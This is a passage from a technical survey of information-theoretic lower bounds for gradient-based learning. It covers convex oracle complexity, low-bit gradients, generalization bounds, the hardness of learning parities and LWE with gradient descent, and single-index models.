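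### When the learner chooses where to look

The formula for $T$ adds up the limits for separate gradients. This is valid if the learner fixes all its parameter settings in advance. In training, however, each setting depends on the earlier gradients, and a well-chosen setting can make the next gradient more informative.

Suppose there are $M$ targets whose losses are almost flat, except that each has its own narrow valley with a slope of 1. In any one valley, only one target in $M$ produces a noticeable gradient, so $V$ is about $1/M$. But if faint slopes elsewhere have led the learner to a particular valley, and it now assigns a 50% probability to that valley being the true target's, the informativeness there is 1/4 under its updated beliefs.

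Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010), in *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*, handle this with the chain rule for mutual information. The total information is the sum of what each gradient adds to everything before it. Choosing the next point adds nothing, because the learner computes it from what it already has. To bound the information in each new gradient, whatever the learner has already inferred about the target, they use the worst case, which is the largest distance $\Delta$ between the gradients of any two targets at any point. This gives at most $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats per gradient. In the valley example $\Delta$ is 1, so the bound is weak. Proofs therefore use families of targets whose gradients are similar everywhere.

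In bandit problems and reinforcement learning, the learner's actions determine what it observes, so a bound based on the worst case over all actions can greatly overestimate the information it receives. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) develops an "interactive Fano method" for these problems. Classical proofs require that no single answer is good for two of the candidate targets. The interactive method instead uses a condition that depends on the algorithm and is stated in terms of "ghost data" drawn from a reference distribution. It can account for the difficulty of both exploring and estimating. In linear bandits, where an action's average reward is a linear function of $d$ unknown numbers, an earlier method based on exploration gave a minimum of order $d/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, while the true order is $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

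### Finding the bottom of a parabola

Raginsky and Rakhlin illustrate their method with the loss $f_\theta(x)=\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, where the learner has to find $\theta$. The gradient at $x$ is $x-\theta$. Without noise, one gradient is enough, because the learner knows $x$ and can subtract the gradient from it to get $\theta$. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the learner needs on the order of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ gradients to locate $\theta$ to within $\varepsilon$.

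To see why, take two candidates for $\theta$ that are $2\varepsilon$ apart. No point is closer than $\varepsilon$ to both, so a learner that can locate the minimum to within $\varepsilon$ can also tell which candidate is right. The two slopes differ by $2\varepsilon$ at every $x$. The informativeness is therefore $\varepsilon^2$ at the start, and it can only fall once the learner begins to favour one candidate. Each gradient carries at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats, and being right 90% of the time takes 0.37 nats, so

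$$T \ge 0.74\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 7,400 gradients.

SGD achieves the same order. With a learning rate of $1/t$ at step $t$, its position after $T$ steps is exactly the average of $T$ independent noisy measurements of $\theta$, and it ends within 0.01 of the minimum 90% of the time after about 27,000 steps. (Raginsky and Rakhlin write the result as $\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ because their $\varepsilon$ is the excess loss, which is half the squared distance.)

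The SNR is a poor guide to information here. It falls towards zero as the learner approaches the minimum, as in the earlier example of estimating a mean, but a gradient measures $\theta$ equally well from any distance, since the learner can subtract $x$. Each gradient adds less information than the last because there is less left to learn. If the learner starts with only a vague idea of $\theta$, the $t$-th gradient adds about $1/(2t)$ nats. Each further decimal place takes another 2.3 nats, which requires a hundred times as many gradients in total.

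Raginsky and Rakhlin prove a general version of this, which they call a "law of diminishing returns". It applies to "anytime" algorithms on smooth, strongly convex losses. An anytime algorithm treats each point it visits as its current best answer, and its worst-case average error shrinks to zero. Each step adds information at most proportional to the remaining error, so no anytime algorithm's worst-case error can shrink faster than $1/t$, the rate that the previous section derived for SGD with persistent noise.

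For losses with a flatter bottom, taking every measurement at the current best answer can greatly increase the number of gradients needed. If the loss is $(x-\theta)^4$, the slope near the minimum is tiny, so a noisy measurement there reveals almost nothing about $\theta$. Under Raginsky and Rakhlin's bounds, an anytime algorithm, which measures at its current best answer, needs on the order of a million gradients to bring the excess loss down to 0.0001, while an unrestricted one needs only about a hundred, ignoring constants. The unrestricted algorithm can take all its measurements far from the minimum, where the slope changes quickly with $\theta$, and then output its estimate.

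### Lower bounds for convex losses

The standard setting for such results is the oracle model, which Nemirovski and Yudin introduced in the 1970s. A method chooses a point, an "oracle" returns a noisy loss and gradient there, and the method uses all the values returned so far to choose the next point. The oracle complexity is the number of queries needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss for the hardest function in a class. It doesn't include computation between queries, so the result limits even methods that would be impractical to run.

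Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*, study convex losses whose slope is at most $L$. The oracle's gradients are correct on average, and their mean squared length is at most $L^2$. If the allowed region contains a cube reaching a distance $r$ from the centre in each of $d$ directions, the error after $T$ queries is at least a constant times

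$$Lr\sqrt{d/T},$$

provided that $T$ is large enough. For a cube with $r=1$, the number of queries is of order $L^2d/\varepsilon^2$. For a ball of radius 1, the largest cube inside has $r=1/\sqrt d$, and the dimension cancels out. SGD matches both results up to a constant factor.

Agarwal and colleagues' proof reduces optimization to identifying the biases of a set of coins, one for each dimension. Each coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ or $\tfrac12-\delta$. They select a large collection of bias patterns, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of the coins, and assign a convex loss to each pattern. No point nearly minimizes two of these losses, so a successful optimizer must have identified the pattern. Identifying a pattern in so large a collection takes at least about $0.097d$ nats of information, apart from small corrections. In one version of the oracle, each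 reply depends on one toss of a randomly chosen coin and so carries at most $16\delta^2$ nats. The optimizer therefore needs on the order of $d/\delta^2$ replies, where $\delta$ depends on the accuracy sought.

This construction avoids the problem of adaptive queries, because the tosses do not depend on which points the learner queries. Even an oracle that returned a whole random function, with all its higher derivatives, would reveal no more than the toss. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that second derivatives and other higher-order information cannot improve the worst-case rate.

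Raginsky and Rakhlin use additive Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ per parameter instead of coins, and require at least 16 dimensions. The table omits constants, and its Gaussian rows give the results for oracles that return only gradients.

| Source | Loss | Region | Gradients needed for an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Convex, slope at most $L$ | Cube, $r=1$ | $L^2d/\varepsilon^2$ |
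| Agarwal and colleagues | Convex, slope at most $L$ | Ball of radius 1 | $L^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Raginsky and Rakhlin | Convex, slope at most 1 | Ball of radius 1 | $d\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Raginsky and Rakhlin | Strongly convex | Ball of radius 1 | $d\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ |

The second and third rows agree when their noise is measured on the same scale, since a variance of $\sigma^2$ per parameter is $d\sigma^2$ in total. Strong convexity improves the dependence on $\varepsilon$ because the targets' gradients are easier to tell apart. The gradients differ by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the strongly convex proof and to $\varepsilon$ in the proof for merely convex losses, so strong convexity makes the limit on the information in each gradient proportional to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$.

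Prior knowledge about the solution can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose only $k$ of the $d$ parameters are nonzero at the minimum, and the oracle bounds each component of the gradient rather than its total length. Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of queries is then of order $k^2\log(d/k)/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ without this knowledge. If $d$ is a million and $k$ is 10, $d^2$ is $10^{12}$ and $k^2\log(d/k)$ is about 1,150. Mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that measures distance differently, achieves the lower figure up to constants as long as $k$ is much smaller than $d$.

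Heavier-tailed noise raises the requirement from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon^3$ if the noisy gradients have a bounded average 1.5th power but may have infinite variance. Raginsky and Rakhlin derive this with the same kind of noise as in the earlier chain problem, where a reply is zero except with a small probability $p$. For two possible targets, each reply carries at most $p\log 2$ nats, however large the nonzero replies are.

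### Gradients sent in few bits

Labs now train large models in low-precision number formats, some with only four bits per number. Rounding discards information, so training with low-bit gradients may take more steps. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (Kim, 2026) derives the minimum number of steps when an encoder compresses each gradient into $b$ bits before the learner receives it.

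The losses are $d$-dimensional parabolas, $\tfrac12|x-\theta|^2$, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ per parameter. Since the encoder knows $x$, it can subtract it from the gradient and recover $\theta$ plus noise. The choice of $x$ makes no difference to what the learner finds out, and optimization becomes the same problem as estimating an average from compressed measurements. For an excess loss of $\varepsilon$, Kim proves that the number of steps is at least of order

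$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\varepsilon}\,\max\Big\{1,\frac db\Big\}.$$

Counting bits gives a much weaker result. The learner needs on the order of $d$ bits to determine the signs of $d$ parameters, so it needs at least about $d/b$ messages. With a million parameters and 100,000 bits per message, that is only about 10 messages, far fewer than the noise would require even without compression. The count is too low because the encoder receives only noisy information about $\theta$, so much of what it sends describes the noise. Kim's proof uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the messages changes when $\theta$ changes slightly. A full gradient carries Fisher information $d/\sigma^2$, and a $b$-bit message carries at most about $1.39\,b/\sigma^2$. In the same example, compression therefore raises the lower bound about sevenfold.

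The penalty disappears from the bound at about 0.72 bits per parameter. Four-bit formats are well above this, so the bound allows them to match full precision. Kim does not claim that they do in practice, and points out that scale factors and occasional high-precision values also use bits. Kim's compression scheme sends a random subset of the slopes and rounds each one up or down at random, so that the result is correct on average. SGD with these messages comes within a factor of $\log d$ of the lower bound. However, the scheme requires a known maximum gradient length, and gradients with Gaussian noise have no maximum. The analysis also assumes that the noise is independent across steps. If the noise at successive steps has a correlation of 0.5, the lower bound triples.

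*On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles* (2025) proves a related lower bound for non-smooth losses and oracles whose replies carry limited information. It shows that letting the oracle use many gradients for each reply does not reduce the number of replies needed.

These results limit the best possible learner. *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics* (2026) studies SGD itself as a random process and bounds how fast the network's parameters can acquire Fisher information about the parameters that generated the data. A limit on SGD may be stricter, since SGD keeps only its current parameters and not a record of every gradient.

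### Information about the training data

Mutual information also appears in a separate group of theorems about SGD, where more of it is worse. (It has a third use in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claim that training has two phases, which concerns information in the network's layers.) These theorems are about generalization, the difference between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start from the known inequality

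$$|\text{generalization gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2R^2\,I(W;S)}{n}},$$

where $W$ is the trained parameters, $S$ is the training set of $n$ examples and $R$ measures the spread of the loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, $R$ is at most ½. If the parameters retain 1,000 nats about 50,000 examples, the average gap is at most 0.1.

This information concerns which examples were in the training set. A network could compute the target function perfectly while retaining nothing about the sample, or memorize the sample without learning anything general. In the lower bounds above, gradient noise hides the target, but in Neu and colleagues' theorem, the variation between examples' gradients leaves traces of the sample in the parameters. If all examples gave identical gradients, the parameters could not reveal which ones were used for training.

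SGD's parameters can retain an enormous amount of information about the sample, so Neu and colleagues add noise to its path, but only in the analysis. Their bound on the generalization gap depends on the gradient variance along the path, how sensitive the gradients are to small changes in the parameters, and how flat the loss is at the end. For smooth losses and one pass through the data, suitably small learning rates give a gap of at most order $n^{-1/3}$ with small batches and $n^{-1/2}$ with batches of about $\sqrt n$ examples. They acknowledge that the better rate for larger batches conflicts with practical experience, and that the small-batch rate is far from tight.

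*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) shows that the approach can fail completely, even on convex problems. In its construction, each example is a random string of 0s and 1s whose length grows exponentially with $n$. By chance, some positions contain a 0 in every training example, and full-batch gradient descent moves the parameters for those positions differently from the rest. The final parameters reveal which positions these were, so they retain information of order at least $n^3$ about the sample. The information-theoretic bound does not shrink as $n$ grows, even though the true generalization gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

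Conditional mutual information, a refined measure, fails on the same problems. Adding Gaussian noise to the final parameters doesn't help either, because there are so many parameters that any noise strong enough to hide the pattern also changes the loss by an amount that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

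## Why does gradient descent fail to learn parities?

A parity function labels an input +1 if an even number of the bits in a hidden set are 1, and −1 otherwise. Gradient descent has trouble learning these functions because the true gradient is almost the same whichever set determines the labels. Finding only part of the set also doesn't improve accuracy. If the set has 15 bits and a learner has found 14 of them, the parity of those 14 still matches the label exactly half the time.

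In a 2017 experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues picked one of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ bits at random and labelled uniformly random inputs with the parity of those bits. Their network had one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These are more than enough units to represent any parity exactly. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $d$ grew, and at around $d=30$ the network did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

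The data contain enough information to identify the set. As Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2, with one unknown per bit that records whether the bit is in the set. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the set in polynomial time. For 30 bits, it needs about 32 random examples on average.

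### Why the gradients are so similar

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if the candidate targets are uncorrelated with one another, the informativeness of the gradient is at most

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{H},F,w) \le \frac{G(w)^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}.$$

$|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidates, and $G(w)^2$ is an upper bound on the mean squared length of $g(x)$, the gradient of the network's output. Two targets are uncorrelated if their product averages to zero over the inputs. Each target's mean square must be at most 1. The theorem covers squared-error loss and, for labels of ±1, common classification losses such as the hinge loss, which penalizes predictions that are wrong or too close to zero.

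Any two different parities are uncorrelated, because their product is the parity of the bits that appear in exactly one of them, which is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half.

The proof for squared-error loss starts from the part of the gradient that depends on the target, which is the average of $h(x)\,g(x)$ up to sign. For a single parameter, this is the correlation between the target and a list of numbers, one for each input. For example, with two input bits, the list for one parameter might be (3, 1, 1, −1).

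| Function | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Correlation with $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ for one parameter | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | – |
| Parity of no bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of the first bit | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Parity of the second bit | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Parity of both bits | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular axes, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared correlations cannot add up to more than the mean square of $g$. In this example, the sum and the mean square are both 3, so the average squared correlation over the four targets is 3/4, a quarter of the mean square. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ targets, the average is at most the mean square divided by $|\mathcal{H}|$, and summing this bound over the parameters gives the theorem. For classification losses, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first split the slope of the loss into a part that is the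 same for both labels and a part that changes sign with the label, and the rest of the proof is the same.

With $d=30$ there are $2^{30}$ parities, so the informativeness is at most about one billionth of $G^2$. The target-dependent part of a single example's gradient is $\pm g(x)$, whose mean squared length can be as large as $G^2$. Averaging over $B$ examples then leaves noise of about $G^2/B$, so a batch needs about a billion examples, roughly the number of distinct inputs, to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Multiplying the network's output by a constant doesn't help, since it scales the signal and the noise equally.

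A wider or deeper network doesn't escape the bound either. For squared-error loss and the full set of $2^d$ parities, the bound is almost an equality when $G^2$ is the exact mean square. The architecture and the weights therefore decide only how the network's sensitivity is divided among the parities. In the table, the three simpler functions receive all of it and the parity of both bits receives none. (An uneven division also makes parities of only a few bits easier for ordinary networks. A random subset of 30 bits usually has about 15 members.)

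The result is an average over targets, so it does not imply that any particular parity is hard for every network. Someone who knows the set could choose initial weights that already compute its parity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM, a network that reads its input in sequence and keeps a memory, can learn the parity of all $d$ bits. It only has to learn to flip one stored value whenever it reads a 1.

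### Learning from averages

The same weakness affects a much larger family of methods, called statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm learns about the data only by submitting a function $q(x,y)$ with values between −1 and 1 and receiving a number within some tolerance $\tau$ of that function's average over the data. About $1/\tau^2$ examples are enough to answer one query. Each component of the true gradient is an average of this kind, so gradient descent with approximate gradients is a statistical query algorithm.

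Any query about labels of ±1 is the sum of a part that ignores the label and a part of the form $y\,\phi(x)$. A learner that knows the input distribution can calculate the average of the first part itself, so only the correlation between the label and $\phi$ provides new information. The squared correlations of $\phi$ with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation of $\tau$ or more with $\phi$. For all the others, zero is a valid answer for the correlation.

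One query rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates out of $2^d$, so a learner needs about $2^d\tau^2$ queries in the worst case. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) proves a general version for correlation queries. It replaces $1/2^d$ with the largest average squared correlation that any single $\phi$ can have with the candidate targets. The paper also calls this quantity a variance, and using it extends the result to targets that are not exactly uncorrelated.

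The minimum number of queries at a tolerance of 0.01 is about $10^{26}$ for 100 bits, but only about 107,000 for 30 bits. The 2017 network had about 9,600 parameters at $d=30$, so each gradient counts as about 9,600 queries, and the minimum alone would allow success within a dozen steps. However, the minimum assumes that each query is designed to test as many new parities as possible, which is not true of an ordinary network's partial derivatives. At 30 bits, the experiment is stronger evidence of difficulty than the query count.

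Michael Kearns introduced statistical queries as a model of learning from noisy data. Random label errors shrink the correlations, but a method based on averages can compensate by using more examples. Gaussian elimination cannot tolerate these errors, because a few wrong equations spoil the solution. Zhao gives the running time of the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm as $2^{O(d/\log d)}$ when a constant fraction of labels is wrong, which is much faster than trying every parity but still far from polynomial.

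### From a weak signal to a failure theorem

With exact arithmetic, a learner could magnify even a small difference between the gradients for different parities and learn from it. Proofs that gradient descent fails therefore assume that the gradients have limited accuracy.

*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) adapts a theorem by Ohad Shamir in which each gradient the learner receives may contain any error smaller than $\delta$. If the true gradient is within $\delta$ of its average over all targets, the learner may receive that average instead, which contains no information about the target. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random target's gradient lies further from the average is at most $\mathrm{Var}/\delta^2$, which is at most $\delta$ if the variance is at most $\delta^3$ everywhere. While the learner receives only averages, the points it chooses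 don't depend on the target either, so this bound applies at each step. After $p/\delta$ steps, the learner has therefore still received no information about the target with probability at least $1-p$.

For 100-bit parities with $G=1$, $\delta$ can be about $10^{-10}$, and the theorem guarantees a 90% chance of failure for about the first billion steps. For 30 bits, the guarantee covers only about the first 100 steps.

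Assuming that the error is chosen to hide the target is pessimistic. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz instead round each slope to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$. They study the hinge loss and start from a network whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. With 100 bits, a million parameters and an output gradient of length at most 1, if $\Delta$ is at least $5\times10^{-12}$, every slope rounds to zero for at least three quarters of the parities. For those parities, training never changes the network, and its loss stays close to that of always predicting zero.

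In real training, sampling noise moves the parameters even when the true gradient is zero, so Malach and Shalev-Shwartz add random noise to each gradient before rounding. They first consider the path the network would take if it followed the noise alone. At nearly every point on this path, for most targets, the true gradient is too small to change the rounded result. The real path is then identical to the noise-only path, and the final network does not depend on the parity. With the same 100 bits and million parameters, and $\Delta=10^{-6}$, this holds for up to about 40 billion steps.

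The theorem also requires a learning rate small enough that the noise cannot push the outputs outside the range from −1 to 1, which is a severe restriction over billions of steps. Rounding to a fixed grid is also cruder than floating-point arithmetic, which can store very small numbers. Small contributions can still get lost when a computer adds them to much larger ones, as when averaging a batch. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens to contributions smaller than about one ten-millionth of the running total.

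Zhao describes a version without rounding, in which the algorithm adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to each of $p$ parameters at every step. Over $T$ steps, errors of up to about $\delta s/(T\sqrt p)$ in each slope change the course of training with probability at most $\delta$, so a statistical query algorithm with that tolerance can simulate the whole run. All these proofs assume that the noise is independent of the target, but the sampling noise in SGD depends on it.

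### Periodic functions and encryption

Parity is a periodic function of a sum: count the relevant bits that are 1, and the label alternates between +1 and −1 as the count rises. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a theorem by Shamir for periodic functions of continuous inputs. The target is $\psi(v\cdot x)$, where $\psi$ is a fixed periodic function and $v$ is an unknown direction of length $r$. For squared-error loss and smooth input distributions, such as Gaussians, the informativeness is at most of order

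$$e^{-\Omega(d)} + e^{-\Omega(r)},$$

where $\Omega$ stands for growth at least proportional to its argument. The gradient thus reveals very little once the dimension and the frequency are both moderately large.

Takhanov illustrates the problem with a target $\psi(ax)$ on the interval from 0 to 1 and a model $\cos(\omega x)$ whose only parameter is $\omega$. The objective is nearly flat, with ripples, except when $\omega is close to a multiple of $2\pi a$, so the slope is useful only when $\omega$ is already near one of these values. At moderate frequencies, Takhanov saw training stagnate for many passes through the data and then reach a minimum within a few more.

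Takhanov's main theorem replaces exact lack of correlation with near pairwise independence. A class of targets is pairwise independent if, for any two different inputs, the labels that a randomly chosen target gives them behave like two independent random draws. The gradient is an average over inputs. If labels at different inputs are almost independent, this average comes out nearly the same for every target, just as the average of many dice rolls is always close to 3.5. For losses with bounded slope, the informativeness is at most of order

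$$G^2\big(\varepsilon + \sqrt{P}\big).$$

$\varepsilon$ measures the departure from pairwise independence, and $P$ is the probability that two randomly drawn inputs are identical. ($-\log P$ is the collision entropy of the inputs.)

This more general result gives a weaker bound. Parities are exactly pairwise independent once the all-zero input is excluded, so $\varepsilon$ is zero. For 30 bits, $\sqrt P$ is about 1/33,000, compared with one billionth in the earlier theorem. For periodic targets with random directions, Takhanov's bound shrinks as the inverse square of the typical frequency, whereas Shamir's shrinks exponentially. Takhanov leaves open whether the slower rate is only due to the proof method.

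The bound also shows that the input distribution matters. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, two parities whose sets differ in $m$ bits have a correlation of $0.8^m$. A learner that has found 14 of the 15 relevant bits is then right 90% of the time. Because a partly correct set now predicts better than chance, the gradient can carry more information about the set.

Takhanov applies this to learning with errors (LWE). Recently standardized encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of this problem. The secret is a list of $n$ numbers, and the label is the sum of the inputs weighted by these numbers, modulo a prime $q$, plus a small random error. With $q=2$ and no errors, this is the parity problem. For uniformly random inputs and realistic sizes ($n=544$ and $q$ around 1,000), the bound is about $10^{-800}$ times a factor that depends on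 the network and the loss.

If all the inputs lie between 0 and $a-1$, the bound rises to roughly $q\,a^{-n/2}$, so an attacker might do better with small inputs. Takhanov reproduces results from an earlier attack called SALSA, in which $n$ was 50 and the secrets contained only zeros and ones, mostly zeros. When $a$ was 40% of $q$, the attack recovered the whole secret. When $a$ was 65% of $q$, it recovered between 74% and 88% of the entries, depending on how many were ones, whereas guessing all zeros would have got 70% to 84% right.

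Small inputs alone are unlikely to explain why attacks on larger problems work. For $n=544$ and uniformly random secrets, even $a=2$ leaves a factor of about $10^{-79}$. The attacks Takhanov discusses target secrets with few possible values. There is no comparable formula for these secrets, so Takhanov computed $\varepsilon$ for small cases with $q$ up to 7. The number of possible secrets explained 74–83% of the variation in $\log\varepsilon$, and adding the range of the inputs raised this to 85–96%. A larger $\varepsilon$ only raises the upper limit on informativeness, so it makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it.

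### How SGD can learn a parity from noise

SGD can learn random parities if the network is built for the purpose. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* for any task that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They clip each slope to between −1 and 1 and round it to a multiple of $\rho$. If the batch size $b$ satisfies $b\rho<1/8$, every such algorithm has a corresponding network of polynomial size on which SGD does essentially as well as the algorithm. For a batch of 100, ten bits of precision are enough, however many input bits the parity has.

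The construction relies on exact counting. The fraction of a batch that has some property is always a multiple of $1/b$, so an answer with an error below $1/(2b)$ reveals the exact number of examples with that property. Abbe and colleagues use such counts to extract a single example:

1. Start with an empty prefix, which every example matches.
2. In a fresh batch, count the examples that match the prefix and, for each remaining bit, how many of the matching examples have a 1 there.
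3. If exactly one example matches, these counts are all 0 or 1 and spell out the example.
4. If several match, add a 0 or a 1 to the prefix, with probabilities in proportion to the counts, and return to step 2. If none match, return to step 2 with the same prefix.

For $n$ input bits, this takes on the order of $n$ batches per example. Once the procedure has enough examples, Gaussian elimination finds the parity.

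To make SGD carry out these steps, Abbe and colleagues design a model whose gradients are the counts. In the simplest case, labels are 0 or 1 and the output is $1-\Phi(x)\cdot w$, where $\Phi$ encodes the properties to count. Since $w$ starts at zero, the model initially predicts 1 for every input, and only examples labelled 0 produce an error. One step with a learning rate of 1 then sets $w$ to the batch average of $\Phi$, with examples labelled 1 counted as zero. Other parts of the network read the stored values and compute the next $\Phi$. Any efficient algorithm can be written as a circuit, which the network contains as a subnetwork.

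This is consistent with the bound on informativeness, which also holds for the constructed network. For any fixed parameters, the true gradient is still almost the same for every parity. The network learns from the sampling noise, which depends on the labels of particular examples.

Larger batches make individual examples harder to recover from the gradient. Abbe and colleagues prove that SGD can do no more than a statistical query algorithm once $b$ exceeds a constant times $\log(Tp)/\rho^2$, for $T$ steps, $p$ parameters and a fixed probability of failure. With ten bits of precision, $1/\rho^2$ is about a million. They do not know what SGD can do between the two limits. Even without randomly sampled batches, full-batch gradient descent on a fixed set of $m$ examples can imitate any efficient learner if $\rho<1/(8m)$.

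Ordinary training often satisfies the condition for small batches. Standard 32-bit numbers have 24 bits of precision, which by this measure is enough for batches of up to about two million examples. The statistical query bound therefore does not prove that ordinary SGD must fail on parities.

Abbe and colleagues do not think real deep learning works like their construction. Its initial weights already contain a program for extracting examples and solving equations, and it uses a special activation function whose flat sections keep training from altering that program. A randomly initialized network has no such program to decode the differences between batches. The construction also uses a different network for each learning algorithm. No single network of practical size could learn everything efficiently learnable, because it would then have to learn every efficiently computable function,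 which is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Restrictions on the network can rule out constructions like this. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a small error only if a related tangent kernel does better than random guessing. A tangent kernel method fits a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters, taken at fixed parameter values. Such linear models do very badly on parities. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove a bound which implies that a linear model with a million fixed features, each between −1 and 1, and a weight vector of length 1,000 improves the average loss on random 100-bit parities by less than one part in a hundred million over always predicting zero. So when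 the conditions hold, gradient descent can learn these parities only if such a small advantage for the tangent kernel is enough.

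## Can the initial gradient predict how long a problem takes to learn?

In many problems the first gradient is weak, but training eventually succeeds. For some of these problems, theorists can predict the number of steps from how quickly the gradient weakens as the number of inputs grows. The predictions depend heavily on the training method. For example, using each batch twice instead of once can cut the predicted number of examples by a factor of a thousand.

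### One hidden direction

In a single-index model, the label depends on the input only through one direction. The input $x$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is $y=f(v\cdot x)$, where $v$ is an unknown vector of length 1. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) study a learner that knows $f$ and only has to find $v$. The learner starts from a random vector $w$ of length 1 and predicts $f(w\cdot x)$. It uses each example for a single SGD step on the squared error and rescales $w$ to length 1 after every step.

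Progress depends on the overlap $m=w\cdot v$, which is 1 when $w$ is correct. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. The vector's overlap with any fixed direction is typically the same size. For $d=1{,}000$, the overlap starts at about 0.03.

The strength of the gradient at this overlap depends on $f$. Apart from a constant, any well-behaved $f$ is a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when $z$ is Gaussian. If $u_j$ is the weight of the polynomial of degree $j$, scaled to have a variance of 1, the average loss is

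$$2\sum_{j\ge1}u_j^2\,(1-m^j).$$

The *information exponent* $k$ is the lowest degree with a nonzero weight. When $m$ is small, the term with $m^k$ dominates the sum, so the slope of the loss is proportional to $m^{k-1}$.

A rough calculation turns this slope into a number of steps. Ignoring constants, a step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the overlap by $\eta m^{k-1}$ on average. A single example's gradient has a squared length of about $d$, and almost all of this is noise perpendicular to $v$. The noise lengthens $w$ by a factor of about $1+\eta^2d/2$, and rescaling $w$ then shrinks the overlap by the same factor. The net gain is largest at $\eta=m^{k-2}/d$, where the overlap grows in each step by a fraction

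$$\frac{m^{2(k-2)}}{2d}.$$

For $k=2$ this fraction is $1/(2d)$ at any overlap, so the overlap takes about $d\log d$ steps to grow from $1/\sqrt d$ to nearly 1. For $k\ge3$ growth is slowest at the start, where the fraction is about $1/(2d^{k-1})$, and the total number of steps is of order $d^{k-1}$. For $k=1$ growth is fast at first and then slows, and the total is about $d$ steps. The table gives the figures for $d=1{,}000$, without constants.

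| $k$ | Example of $f(z)$ | Slope at the start | SNR of one example | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $z$, $z^3$, ReLU | 1 | $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 |
| 2 | $z^2$ | 0.03 | $10^{-6}$ | 7,000 |
| 3 | $z^3-3z$ | 0.001 | $10^{-9}$ | 1 million |
| 4 | $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 0.00003 | $10^{-12}$ | 1 billion |

For $k\ge3$, the number of examples needed to learn the problem is about $d$ times smaller than the inverse of the initial SNR. The initial overlap is so small that a tiny movement in the right direction doubles it, and each doubling strengthens the gradient.

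Ben Arous and colleagues prove that one-pass SGD with a suitable learning rate succeeds with these numbers of examples, apart from extra logarithmic factors, if the initial overlap is positive. They also prove that it fails with substantially fewer. For $k\ge2$, the initial search uses nearly all the data, because SGD needs only about $d$ more examples once the overlap is sizeable. In their simulations with $d=3{,}000$, runs starting from an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly for both $z^2$ and $z^3-3z$. From random starts, $z^3-3z$ took far longer than either $z^2$ or $z^3$.

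The exponent also depends on the learner's function. If the labels come from $z^2-1$ and the learner tries to fit them with $z$, the average loss is the same at every overlap, so $w$ keeps wandering at random. With other mismatches, SGD finds the direction only approximately. In one example, the overlap rises to about 0.71 and stays there.

### Sparse parities

A sparse parity depends on only $k$ of the $n$ input bits. If 3 of 30 bits matter, there are 4,060 possible sets of relevant bits, compared with about a billion if any number may matter. Twelve labels could in principle identify the set, but a statistical query algorithm needs on the order of $n^k$ queries.

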